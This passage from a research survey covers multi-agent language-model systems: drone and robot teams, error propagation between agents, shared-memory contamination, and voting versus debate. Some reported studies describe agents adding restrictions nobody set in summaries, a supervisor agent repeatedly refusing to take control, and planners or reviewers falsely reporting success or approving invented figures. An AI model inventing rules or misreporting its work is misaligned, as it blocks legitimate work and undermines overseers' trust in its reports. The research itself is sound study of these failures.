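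In the first flight, the system took control and the aircraft flew their routes, but one missed its final waypoint in windy conditions. Reaching that waypoint was the trigger for flying home, so the aircraft needed a manual override. In the second flight, the Supervisor did not take control after take-off, reporting that safety conditions were not met. The researchers suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the same thing happened in the third flight. They then revised the safety-related part of the prompt, and the fourth flight went as planned. During that flight, the operator unexpectedly asked for one aircraft to return early and another to take over its waypoints, and the agents did so.

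Ludwig and colleagues count the first flight as a success with one exception, but only the fourth flight met all four of their own conditions for success. The language model handled an unplanned order given in ordinary language, which rigid software often cannot do. The failures occurred where the model's output interacted with real sensors and flight software.

Refusing control is safer than accepting it wrongly, since the pilots were still flying. But a prompt is a poor way to enforce a safety rule, because a change of wording can change the result, and one good flight after a revision is little evidence that the fault is fixed. The researchers recommend deterministic safety logic, which is ordinary program code that always gives the same answer for the same readings. They also want a fallback for refused handovers, because the operator could only keep repeating the command. A newer model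 would probably interpret orders better than GPT-4o, but it would still have to deal with noisy sensors and with differences in how manufacturers implement ArduPilot's interface.

### Success rates in simulation and on hardware

Simulations allow far more trials than live flights. *MultiUAV-Plat* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,500 simulated drone tasks. The agent receives only what its drones can sense nearby, and a hidden program checks whether it has completed the task. With a general-purpose agent loop, the model Doubao 2 Pro completed 30.6% of the tasks. A workflow designed for drones, with separate stages for observation, planning and verification, raised this to 57.9%. With the stronger DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same workflow raised the success rate from 63.6% to 70.3%. The added structure helped the weaker model more, as it did with Microsoft's panel of simulated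 doctors.

The best combination completed only 54% of multi-drone coordination tasks, compared with 98% of basic operations. It passed an average of 85% of the checks within each task, so it left only part of the work undone in many of the missions it failed.

Yu and colleagues compared giving each robot its own model with having one model plan for the whole team. Their simulated teams packed objects, sorted coloured solids and made sandwiches. In their own system, each robot's model chooses its actions, and the robots elect a leader at the start and discuss progress at intervals. In the other system, COHERENT, one model receives all the robots' observations and issues every command. Both systems used GPT-4o. In teams with four types of robot, Yu and colleagues' system succeeded in 86% of trials and COHERENT in 56%.

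One failed run shows how a mistake by a central planner can idle a whole team. The robots had to collect a book, a fork and some soap, but the central model counted toothpaste as one of the three. It treated the job as nearly done and kept instructing the robots to wait, although the fork was still missing. The decentralised system used about 1.8 times as many tokens, however, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

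The results look better on hardware than in simulation. The first three rows of the table are from Borate and colleagues, and the last two are from Yu and colleagues.

| Team and task | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Walking and wheeled robots recover a dropped object | 9 of 10 |
| An arm and three wheeled robots deliver a ball | 8 of 8 |
| The same team, with a person's help after the ball misses the box | 5 of 5 |
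| Three robots collect objects indoors, using a small model trained for such tasks | 8 of 8 |
| The same three robots, using GPT-4o | 5 of 8 |

In the recovery task, someone knocked an object off a walking robot's back, and a wheeled robot with an arm had to interrupt its own job to pick it up. The arm could not reach the walking robot's back while it was standing, so the Task Manager told the walking robot to sit down first. The one failure came from a new plan whose steps were in the wrong order.

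These figures do not show that real robots are easier to control than simulated ones, because the hardware trials repeat a few set-ups that the researchers had prepared, whereas the drone benchmark covers a wide range of missions. The samples are also small. A team with a true success rate of only 69% would have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times out of eight.

*Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (2026) measured the gap between planning and execution in a single robot. The language model planned all ten household tasks correctly, but the robot completed only six. A better planner would not have prevented the three failures that the researchers analysed, in which the vision software did not recognise an object or a person, or the robot lost track of its own position.

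A language model may also add little when the mission is known in advance. In the simulation by Tuzov and colleagues, a script with fixed assignments finished a five-part mission in an average of 204 simulated seconds, compared with 252 and 260 for two language models. The comparison is loose because the software versions differed. All the compared runs succeeded, but the researchers had replaced two incomplete runs after a software change, so these results can't be used as a success rate.

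### Invented objects and abilities

A robot planner that hallucinates may call for a skill that no robot has. *Physical Agentic AI* (2026) tested a planner for a simulated team that included a drone and a rover. With no information about the robots' skills, only 51% of the skills in the planner's plans existed. Adding a list of the real skills to the prompt raised this to 96%.

Telling the model what was possible improved its plans, but faulty steps still reached the robots at a rate of 23%, including steps that were impossible in the current situation. When the researchers planted eight faults, all eight faulty steps were sent to the robots, and six set a robot in motion. The rate fell to zero only when separate software checked each step and blocked the faulty ones.

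Such a check can only compare a plan with what the system knows about. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) points out that most language-model planners assume that the objects named in an order exist. If someone asks for a red toolbox and there is none, the plan may use only skills the robot has and still send it to search for something that isn't there.

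A plan can also be wrong even when every action in it is real. In five of 13 simulated runs by Tuzov and colleagues, the model sent a robot to collect cargo that another robot was already due to carry, although each assignment was valid by itself. The researchers added a rule that removes the extra robot, but such a rule only catches mistakes that someone has thought of.

Some developers force the model's output into a fixed format, which rules out unknown types of action but has an unpredictable effect on quality. In an offline test by Tuzov and colleagues, the format raised the share of acceptable plans from 70% to 78% for one small model but cut it from 87% to 19% for a larger model from the same family.

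### Plans that break physical limits

Language models often plan actions that an agent's body cannot perform. *SIMMER* (2026), a benchmark of executable plans, found that this was the most common cause of immediate failure in all the models it tested. In a typical plan, an agent that can hold only one object was instructed to grab an egg while still holding a bowl. In a team, the planner has to keep track of what several different bodies can do. In *IMR-LLM* (2026), which plans for industrial robots, the model began to assign operations to robots that could not reach them as the tasks became more complex. Models can also plan without accounting for a robot's remaining energy, or send two robots to use the same equipment at once.

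One safeguard is to have the language model write down the problem and a classical planner solve it. In *Hierarchical LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework with Prompt Optimization for Multi-Robot Task Planning* (2026), language models translate each part of an order into a formal planning language, and the planner then finds a sequence of actions. On a simulated benchmark, the system succeeded on 95% of compound tasks, 84% of complex ones and 60% of vaguely worded ones. The planner guarantees that the plan solves the written problem, but not that the written problem matches what the person wanted, which is hardest to establish when the order is vague.

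Formal constraints can also cover time and space. *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) uses a notation that can express requirements such as reaching an area within a set time and never entering a no-fly zone. The system translates a natural-language order into this notation, repairs faulty translations and plans a route. A real drone patrolled a test site with no-fly zones in the required time and found a person waiting for rescue. The demonstration used one aircraft, and the guarantee again depends on the translation being correct.

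Tuzov and colleagues recorded a translation error that passed the format check. The operator asked for a column, with robots one behind another, but the model's plan placed them side by side. The robots assembled that way, and the mistake had no visible effect until the route planner found no path for such a wide group. In an open field, they could have driven off in the wrong formation.

Developers can also run a plan in simulation before robots carry it out. Simulation exposes many collisions and unreachable targets, but only for conditions that the simulator includes. Ludwig and colleagues had simulated similar missions extensively, yet the live flights still produced behaviour they had not seen before.

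### Outdated views of the scene

A planner works from a description of the scene, and the description goes out of date as robots and people move things. The usual safeguard is to observe the result of each action and replan if necessary. In simulations by Yu and colleagues, removing this feedback cut their specially trained model's success rate from 85% to 52%.

Giving the model a longer history can help or harm performance. When each robot remembered 15 past steps instead of 10, GPT-4o's success at packing objects rose from 65% to 89%. But when the list of objects changed partway through, the longer memory reduced success from 71% to 56%, probably because the old goal stayed in the prompt. Robots therefore need a way to remove outdated information from memory.

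Feedback can be wrong or incomplete. In the real-world trials, GPT-4o judged from camera images whether an action had worked, but sometimes wrongly reported success. In one of the simulated runs by Tuzov and colleagues, the route planner reported that all agents had arrived while one requested robot was still at its starting position. An earlier replan had dropped that robot from the list, so the planner checked only the others, which had all arrived. The researchers recommend reporting the requested, planned, skipped and arrived robots separately so that omissions are visible.

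### Delay and lost contact

The scene keeps changing while a model computes its answer. In Yu and colleagues' trials, messages between robots took about a thousandth of a second, so nearly all the delay came from the models and the robots' movements. For safety, the researchers allowed up to two minutes for each action, and a complete trial typically took more than ten minutes. Such delays are acceptable when tidying a room but too long for avoiding a moving vehicle.

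Large models usually run on distant servers, so the robots depend on a radio link. *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field* (2025) reports that field teams had to set up their own radio network with relays, and that robots may still leave its range. The robots then need enough onboard software to continue without the model and return to an area with a signal.

Robots can also plan for interruptions in communication. In *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (2025), an aircraft and a ground vehicle build maps as they move and share them whenever they are in contact. The system carried out seven different missions given in ordinary language, some over distances of up to a kilometre. But between contacts, each robot has only its own observations and the last map it received, so one may search an area the other has already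 covered.

The drone workflow by Zhang and colleagues gives priority to a safe fallback (hovering, returning home or landing) when an agent is uncertain. None of these is safe everywhere, because hovering drains the battery, a direct route home may cross an obstacle, and the ground below may be a road. A fallback also needs a reliable trigger. In Ludwig and colleagues' first flight, the order to return depended on reaching a final waypoint, so an aircraft that missed the waypoint did not head home.

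A person can take over when the robots have no safe option left. In *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (2026), a remote operator resolves a failed physical action, and the language model then continues from the result. This can save a task that replanning would not fix, such as picking up an object that a robot keeps dropping. But the operator cannot help when the robot has lost contact.

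## How false statements pass from agent to agent

An agent that receives text from another agent often has only that text to work from, whereas a robot that plans from an outdated map has sensors that can correct the map. If the text contains an invented fact, the agent may repeat it, build on it or correct it, depending largely on what other information it has access to.

### What messages, summaries and shared records leave out

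Agents pass on information through messages, summaries for whoever continues the work, and shared records such as files or memory stores.

A message between agents usually contains a decision but not how uncertain the sender was about it. If a model gives two search queries almost equal probability and sends one, the receiving agent cannot tell that the choice was close. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this effect confidence laundering. When they attached a signal of uncertainty to the message, every receiving model they tested became less overconfident. A single confidence score is only a partial remedy, because it shows that something may be wrong but not what.

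Messages also lose detail and sources. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested a system in which agents interview a person, extract the main points and use them to answer other people's questions. Each handoff lost or distorted information, and generalities replaced specific details. The agents answered with equal confidence whether they were relaying stated facts, inferences or uncertain claims.

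Objections and restrictions can change as well. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs in which an order to stop becomes a caveat, or one agent's dissent is lost among repeated statements of agreement. Summaries can also add rules that nobody set. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found unsupported restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries by two open-weight models, and unsupported permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. It is unclear whether the invented restrictions affect the next agent, since one test found no significant effect and a follow-up found only a fragile one. A vague line in the prompt, "Some actions need approval", caused some of the unsupported restrictions. Replacing it with an explanation of where requirements come from cut their rate from 1.8% to 0.3% on new types of task.

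Summaries lose the most information when agents write them from earlier summaries. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested this with 56 small text games whose rules the player has to work out. A single agent played each game eight times and kept its whole history. In a chain of eight agents, each played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. By the eighth game, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after two and a half to four games. A 300-character note can state all the rules, and with such a note even the weakest model won 96% of its games, so the length limit was not the main problem.

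Liu then varied what the agents could read. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores (out of 5) in the later games, for the ten games in which its chain lost most.

| What agents received from earlier games | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note by an agent that saw only the previous note and its own game | 1.65 |
| A note by an agent that could read the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
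| The full record, with one agent playing every game | 4.24 |

Changing the agent did not lower the score. Compressing the record once lowered it by about 0.8 points, and compressing summaries repeatedly lowered it by another 1.8. A clue may make sense only alongside later observations, and it is lost if the first writer has no reason to mention it.

False statements tended to stay in the notes. When this model's note got a rule wrong, the next note repeated the mistake 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. Late notes misstated only about 6% of the rules, however, so most of their errors were omissions. Liu does not claim that losses of this size occur in real work, which is messier than these games.

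If one agent writes a false claim in a shared record and two others read and restate it, the claim appears to have three independent sources. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six agents shared a record for six rounds, and then another agent answered questions using only that record. When the record contained a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the answering agent asserted the claim 97% to 99% of the time.

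Filtering the record is difficult because false entries look like true ones. In an example from *ConsistencyGate* (2026), an entry gives Alice's graduation year as 2015 when the source gives 2012, and the wrong year is as relevant and recent as the right one. *When Not to Write Memory* (2026) proposes treating repeated claims as correlated evidence instead of counting them as votes, but a filter then has to recognise copies. In tests by Li and colleagues, filters that required two independent sources admitted 12% to 31% of false claims and only 5% to 13% of true ones. A rule that accepted only uncontradicted statements from authoritative sources worked better, with the reader repeating false claims 6% to 9% of the time. But this rule relies on correct labels, so a false claim labelled as authoritative can still get through.

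### One invented figure, step by step

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, follow an invented figure through a team of agents that writes financial reports. The researcher agent, which extracts numbers from company filings, reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. At this point, anyone with the filing can catch the mistake by comparing the two numbers.

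The analyst agent receives only the researcher's text and calculates that costs rose by 8.3%. That percentage does not appear in the filing, so a checker has to look up two years' costs and redo the calculation. The researcher's cost figure also starts to look established because the percentage agrees with it, even though the analyst calculated the percentage from that figure.

The writer agent then reports "significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. On the example's own numbers, costs had fallen, since an 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies $65.7 billion the year before, so the report explains a cost increase that did not happen. In the full team, a reviewer reads the report without the filings and can check only whether the text is consistent. Because it is, the reviewer approves it, which makes the figure look even more reliable.

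Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers in the researcher agent's output on 140 questions. GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without the sources, flagged 72.0% of them in the researcher's text, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% after the review. Part of this decline may be harmless, because the auditor can't flag numbers that are no longer in the text. In another experiment, with a different model running the team, about 39% of the false numbers were gone from the final report although nobody had checked it.

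In that experiment, software also compared the numbers with reference values after each handoff and passed on corrections. Only 16.2% of the false numbers then survived, compared with 58.4% when the software checked only the finished report. This comparison is biased towards early checks because the final check was not designed to correct anything. Still, the check after the researcher agent alone caught 75.4% of the false numbers, and adding two later checks raised this only to 76.9%.

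### A chain in which the hallucination score fell

Later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer.

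The researchers split every answer into claims that a checker can assess separately. A sentence about photosynthesis, for instance, might contain one claim about where it takes place and another about what it produces. Software compared each claim with a list of verified facts and calculated

r = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where s is the claim's similarity to the closest verified fact, ψ is its similarity to typical patterns of hallucination, and λ sets the weight of those patterns. A language model also judged whether the claim was correct, unsupported, fabricated or contradictory, and the researchers converted its judgement into a probability of hallucination, q. The hallucination score of an answer is

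H = w × (average r) + (1 − w) × (average q),

where w is larger when the claims match the verified facts closely and consistently. The amplification factor is A = H(last) / H(first), so a value below 1 means that the score fell along the chain.

| Chain | H, first agent | H, last agent | A | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.84 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
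| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.64 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

Answers thus became slightly less accurate as their hallucination score improved. Changes to individual claims at the handoffs help to explain this. Agents corrected 35.2% of claims and made another 19.4% less risky, while 21.3% remained hallucinations and 7.3% got worse. But they also deleted 11.4% outright and distorted or needlessly removed a further 3.8% that had been correct.

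Suppose the list contains ten verified facts, and the first answer makes ten claims, of which eight match the list and two are false. If the next agent deletes both false claims and one true one, the answer has no false claims left but covers seven facts instead of eight. Vagueness can have a similar effect, since saying that the Colosseum opened in the first century is harder to fault than naming a year, but less informative. Jamshidi and colleagues define factual accuracy only as agreement between claims and verified facts, so it is unclear how much omissions count.

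The hallucination score measures how far an answer is from a list of reference facts and how suspicious it looks to a model judge, so it can differ from the share of claims that are false. GPT-5.3's answers averaged 0.42 even though their factual accuracy was 0.79. Text similarity mainly measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, so a sentence with a wrong date can closely resemble the correct one. A true claim scores badly if it isn't on the list. The model judge can catch some of these cases but may make the same factual errors as the writers. A falling score therefore can't establish that answers contained fewer errors.

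The main experiment also seems to have used the models in a fixed order. The averages by model are identical to the averages by position, as they would be if GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA last, so part of the fall in scores may reflect differences between the models. A separate comparison of all six orders suggests that position matters too, since GPT-5.3 scored 0.418 when it came first and 0.326 or 0.338 when it came last. By that measure, a little over half of the fall in three-agent chains comes from seeing earlier answers.

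Jamshidi and colleagues announce tests with planted errors and with chains of five and seven agents, but report no results for them. In their mathematical model, each score depends on the previous one (hᵢ = αhᵢ₋₁ + δ). If α is between 0 and 1, the score in a long chain settles at δ / (1 − α). The average scores from the short chains do not confirm this levelling off, since they imply a fall of 0.071 at the first handoff and a larger one, of 0.079, at the second.

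The three-agent chain had a lower hallucination score than a single model that retrieved documents before answering (0.272 against 0.352), but it was also less accurate (0.769 against 0.815), so it was not clearly better.

### Why errors shrink in some teams and spread in others

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built teams with six common software frameworks and planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent came to rely on the notice, including agents whose job was to review the work. Errors that started with a central agent also spread much further than errors that started with a worker agent. The test was severe, since agents normally trust their instructions and the notice sounded plausible.

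*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations and found that longer chains generally distorted them more. This setup differs from the hallucination cascade in whether agents have access to the original material. An agent that sees the original question can answer it anew, while one that sees only the latest version has to work with whatever earlier agents kept. The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of seeing the question.

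The evidence is stronger for giving agents independent sources. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared debates on the same questions with and without retrieved documents. The documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require several facts. Agents can also check claims against what they learned in training, if it covers the subject. Any of the models in the hallucination cascade could correct a mistake about photosynthesis this way, but no agent could work out Boeing's costs from memory. The cascade accordingly scored much better on photosynthesis (0.265) than on black holes (0.487), where lower scores are better.

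*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) studies agents that accept a wrong message even though they have enough evidence to correct it. Instructions to check can counter this. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) found that without clear roles and checks, errors built up and accuracy fell below that of a competent single model, while structured handoffs with clear accountability improved it. Most failures that the team could not repair began with a flawed plan. A reviewer also needs something to compare the statement with, since the role alone did not stop the planted notice or the Boeing figure.

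### Signs of trouble in a discussion

Pitre and colleagues also classified what goes wrong when agents discuss a question. They ran 7,300 tasks, mostly as debates of up to five rounds, and analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models summarised and labelled the failures, and the researchers revised the labels. The taxonomy has six categories, and one debate can fall into several.

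| Category | Typical failure | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery and correction | Agents keep a wrong interpretation after a correction | 94.9% |
| Consensus and decision | Agents agree before anyone has verified the answer | 83.4% |
| Coordination | A moderator leaves a conflict unresolved or picks the wrong answer | 53.0% |
| Tools and evidence | Agents rely on weak or invented evidence, or ignore a tool's result | 44.5% |
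| Reasoning and understanding of the task | An agent guesses or misreads the question | 43.3% |
| Communication | An agent contributes little or keeps information to itself | 14.2% |

Annotators who had not seen the taxonomy described the problems in 200 failed debates, and 93.4% of the errors they found fitted one of its detailed labels. The taxonomy does not cover teams that work mainly through files or shared memory. The figure for failed recovery is high partly by definition, because a group that ends with a wrong answer has not recovered from its mistakes.

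Of 500 successful debates, 91.2% also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were as common as in failed debates, at 35%, but premature agreement was much rarer, at 20% compared with 71% in failed debates. The labelling model may have widened this gap because it knew which debates had failed but not how the successful ones had ended.

New errors peaked in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers. Pitre and colleagues therefore trained a simple statistical model to predict, after each round, whether a particular error would begin in the next one. The model used the agents' answers and stated confidence but not the text of their messages. They tested it on 304 debates, paired so that one group answered a question correctly and the other answered it wrongly.

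| Error | AUROC | Share of errors with a warning beforehand | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature agreement | 0.75 | 69% | 60% |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 0.78 | 70% | 52% |
| Failure to recover after an agent answers "unknown" | 0.96 | 74% | 88% |

AUROC measures how well the model ranks dangerous rounds above safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The "unknown" case is easy to predict because the warning sign is visible. A rule that warned whenever an agent answered "unknown" did about as well as the trained model.

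These warnings predict the error one round ahead, but they don't predict a wrong final answer. In the paired debates, where the labelling model knew none of the outcomes, all three errors were almost as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't. This suggests that much of the earlier gap in premature agreement came from the labelling or from differences between the questions. A warning is a reason to check the evidence before the next round, but not to reject the group's answer. The agents' stated confidence is no better guide to whether the answer is right, since in the final round it averaged 93 out of 100 in correct debates and 89 in wrong ones.

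## Voting, debate and group decisions

Agents can answer a question as a group without discussing it. Each agent answers alone, and ordinary software then picks the most common answer. Researchers disagree about whether discussion improves on such a vote. The result depends largely on whether the agents make their mistakes independently.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three agents are. The chance that exactly k agents are right is the number of ways to choose k agents out of five, times 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁵⁻ᵏ.

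| Agents that are right | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 10 × 0.343 × 0.09 | 30.9% |
| Four | 5 × 0.2401 × 0.3 | 36.0% |
| Five | 1 × 0.168 | 16.8% |
| At least three | | 83.7% |

A majority vote among five agents that are each right 70% of the time cuts the error rate from 30% to about 16%, but only if their errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model often make the same mistake. Suppose that in half of all cases all five give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that in the other half their errors are independent. The vote then helps only in the second half, so the group is right 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 83.7% = 76.8% of the time, and half of the gain is lost. Even a thousand such agents could not do better than 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 100% = 85%.

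If each agent is right less than half the time, a majority vote on a yes-or-no question is less accurate than a single agent. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time. The loss of accuracy is smaller when agents tend to give the same answer, because the group then performs more like one agent.

With more than two options, a vote can work even when most agents are wrong. Suppose each agent picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The wrong votes scatter, and the most common answer among five agents is right about 51% of the time if a coin settles ties. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove a general version for N independent agents and K options. If the right answer leads the most popular wrong one by Δ, and N > K/Δ², the vote succeeds with a probability of at least

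1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²).

This bound is conservative. In the example, it applies only to groups of more than 100 agents and reaches 99% at 1,000. But it implies that a large group will probably choose the right answer as long as that answer is the most likely one. When a wrong answer is more likely, adding agents makes the group more likely to choose it.

### What happens in a debate

In a debate, the agents see one another's answers before they vote. Suppose five agents first work out 4 + 6 × 3 + 10 − 8 ÷ 2 separately. Three get 28, which is right, and two get 36 because they added 4 and 6 before multiplying.

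The software then sends every agent the question, its own last answer and the other agents' answers, with their reasoning, and asks it to revise. An agent that said 36 may notice its mistake, but one that said 28 may also switch to 36. If one agent does so and the others keep their answers, 36 has the majority. After a fixed number of rounds, the software counts the final answers. Three rounds of revision add 15 model calls to the five needed for a vote on the first answers.

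### Why debate may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain mathematically why these extra calls may achieve little. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights, one for each possible answer. An agent with a weight of 7 on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one gives the right answer 70% of the time. In each round, every agent looks at everyone's last answer, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave it.

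With five such agents, 3.5 answers are right on average. The expected new weights are therefore 10.5 and 4.5, and the expected belief in the right answer is 10.5/15, or 70%, as before. In a single debate it can move either way. If all five agents happen to be right, it rises to 80%, and if only two are right, it falls to 60%. In general, for an agent with belief p and total weight A that sees n answers, the expected new belief is

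(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. The result assumes that each answer counts the same, however good the argument for it, and that an agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it listens to. The second assumption holds for identical agents that all see one another and for agents that see only their own answers. It can fail for agents connected in a line or a ring, and for a mix of different models.

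The theorem concerns each agent's belief, but the accuracy of a vote also depends on how the agents' errors relate. In the example, a vote before the debate is right 83.7% of the time. After one round, each agent is still right 70% of the time on average, but a vote is right only 82.6% of the time, because debate in this model moves all five beliefs together, which correlates the agents' errors without adding any knowledge. If the starting weights are 0.7 and 0.3, which makes the agents easier to sway, a vote after one round is right 78% of the time.

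Choi and colleagues tested groups of five agents on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They tried three debate topologies, each with two, three and five rounds. The table gives average accuracy. For debate, it shows the set-up with the highest average out of the nine for each model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
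| Best debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote's largest advantage was in arithmetic, where it scored 99% with Qwen and no debate exceeded 84%. Debate scored higher on some other subjects, such as common-sense questions, where the best debate with Qwen scored 86% and the vote 83%. Three GPT-4 agents showed the same pattern, but most differences were about one percentage point.

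Real agents only roughly follow the martingale model. For most subjects, the average agent's accuracy hardly changed between the first and fifth rounds, but Qwen's accuracy in formal logic fell from 49% to 40%. So debate can reduce accuracy, at least with a small model.

The way software extracts agents' answers can also change whether debate or voting scores higher. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 75% and voting 67% when the software used an older method to extract answers from the text. When Choi and colleagues told agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting 94%. Some earlier reports of gains from debate may therefore be due to misread answers.

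Choi and colleagues also tried to make debates favour correct answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, average accuracy with Qwen rose from 73% to 76%, still slightly below a plain vote. When they used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, accuracy reached 82% to 84%. Real teams have no answer key, but the test shows how much accuracy debates lose when agents abandon correct answers.

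### When debate can beat a vote

The assumption that every answer counts the same is the easiest to dispute, because a sound argument ought to persuade more than a faulty one. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from a model in which it does. Each agent answers according to some understanding of the question, which they call a latent concept. After reading the other answers, an agent updates its belief in each concept θ:

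P(θ | x, z₁, …, zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ),

where x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the answers. The right concept starts with an advantage, because the question fits it better than any other. If at least one first answer also fits the right concept best, the theorem says that debate is more accurate on average than a vote on the first answers.

Hu and colleagues also assume that answers are independent once the concept is fixed. They concede that this may fail when agents copy one another or share strong biases, as instances of the same model often do. Suppose each of five answers is twice as likely under a mistaken concept as under the right one. An agent that treats the answers as independent multiplies the odds of the mistaken concept by 2⁵ = 32, but if all five repeat a single error, the correct factor is 2. *MoLaCE* (2025) likewise concludes from a similar formula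 that debate can strengthen correct ideas when answers are diverse but can entrench a shared misconception when they are correlated.

In addition to their theoretical argument, Hu and colleagues report that debate beat majority voting when models judged other models' output. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different conditions. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a team should debate only when another agent is likely to supply a useful correction.

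In this system, a leader model first answers alone. The software then checks the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer. If they indicate confidence, the answer stands. Otherwise, one agent challenges the answer, and the leader revises it. If confidence is still low, the system consults a second agent and then possibly a third. The table compares this method with others on two sets of mathematics problems.

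| Method | Gemini 2.0 Flash, mixed difficulty | Tokens per problem | GPT-4.1-mini, hardest problems | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 80.0% | 700 | 79.8% | 1,600 |
| Vote among seven | 86.4% | 5,200 | 84.7% | 11,700 |
| Debate among three | 74.8% | 11,800 | 86.4% | 29,100 |
| Debate only when unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 | 86.6% | 2,600 |

Ordinary debate did much worse than a vote in one case and slightly better in the other. Selective debate was only marginally more accurate than the best alternative. In the first set, it beat voting by four problems out of 500. Its main advantage is that it used about a fifth as many tokens as the vote. But it can't help when the leader is confidently wrong. In a separate check on mathematics problems, about one in seven of the most confident answers was wrong.

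In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed two other features of debate. First, they sampled ten answers instead of five and started the debate with the five that differed most from one another. This raised the chance that at least one starting answer was correct from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 74% to 90% with Llama3.1-8B.

Second, they trained agents to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take one another's confidence into account. If confident answers are right more often, the martingale property no longer holds, and the expected belief in the right answer rises. In the earlier example of five agents with weights of 7 and 3, if right answers add 1.2 instead of 1, and wrong ones add 0.8, the expected belief rises from 70% to about 73% in one round.

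With both changes, accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 36% with Qwen and 35% with Llama, compared with 34% and 29% for a vote. Much of this gain may come from the training, because a control group that started from diverse answers and learned to pick the best one, without any reward for accurate confidence, scored 35% with both models. Diversity alone lowered Qwen's accuracy on the broadest test to 74%, from 76% for a vote, possibly because choosing answers for variety brings rare mistakes into the debate and hides how rare they were.

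### Corrections and collapses

An average can hide large effects in both directions. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted how often debate fixed a wrong majority answer (a correction) and how often it overturned a right one (a collapse). The table shows the results for 200 multiple-choice questions that three copies of GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, debated for three rounds.

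| | Final majority right | Final majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First majority right | 146 | 6 |
| First majority wrong | 5 | 43 |

Accuracy fell only from 76% to 75.5%, but the debate changed the outcome on 11 questions.

Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses in 6,925 debates with 14 models. They calculated that always keeping the first majority would have prevented 251 of these collapses but lost 804 corrections, so debate raised accuracy by roughly eight percentage points overall.

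The first vote was a weak baseline, which limits how strongly this result counts against the view that voting produces most of the gains. Only three agents voted, with up to ten options, so they could easily all choose different answers. When they did, the software picked the answer that came first alphabetically. This tie-break decided about 10% of the votes in the subset that the researchers checked, so some "corrections" may have replaced an arbitrary choice. Each debate also used four times as many model calls as the vote, so a vote among twelve independent answers would have been a fairer comparison.

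However, the extra calls alone may not explain the gain. In a follow-up with reasoning models, agents that revised their answers privately ended with fewer correct answers than agents that saw their peers' answers. Corrections and collapses occurred with every reasoning model tested.

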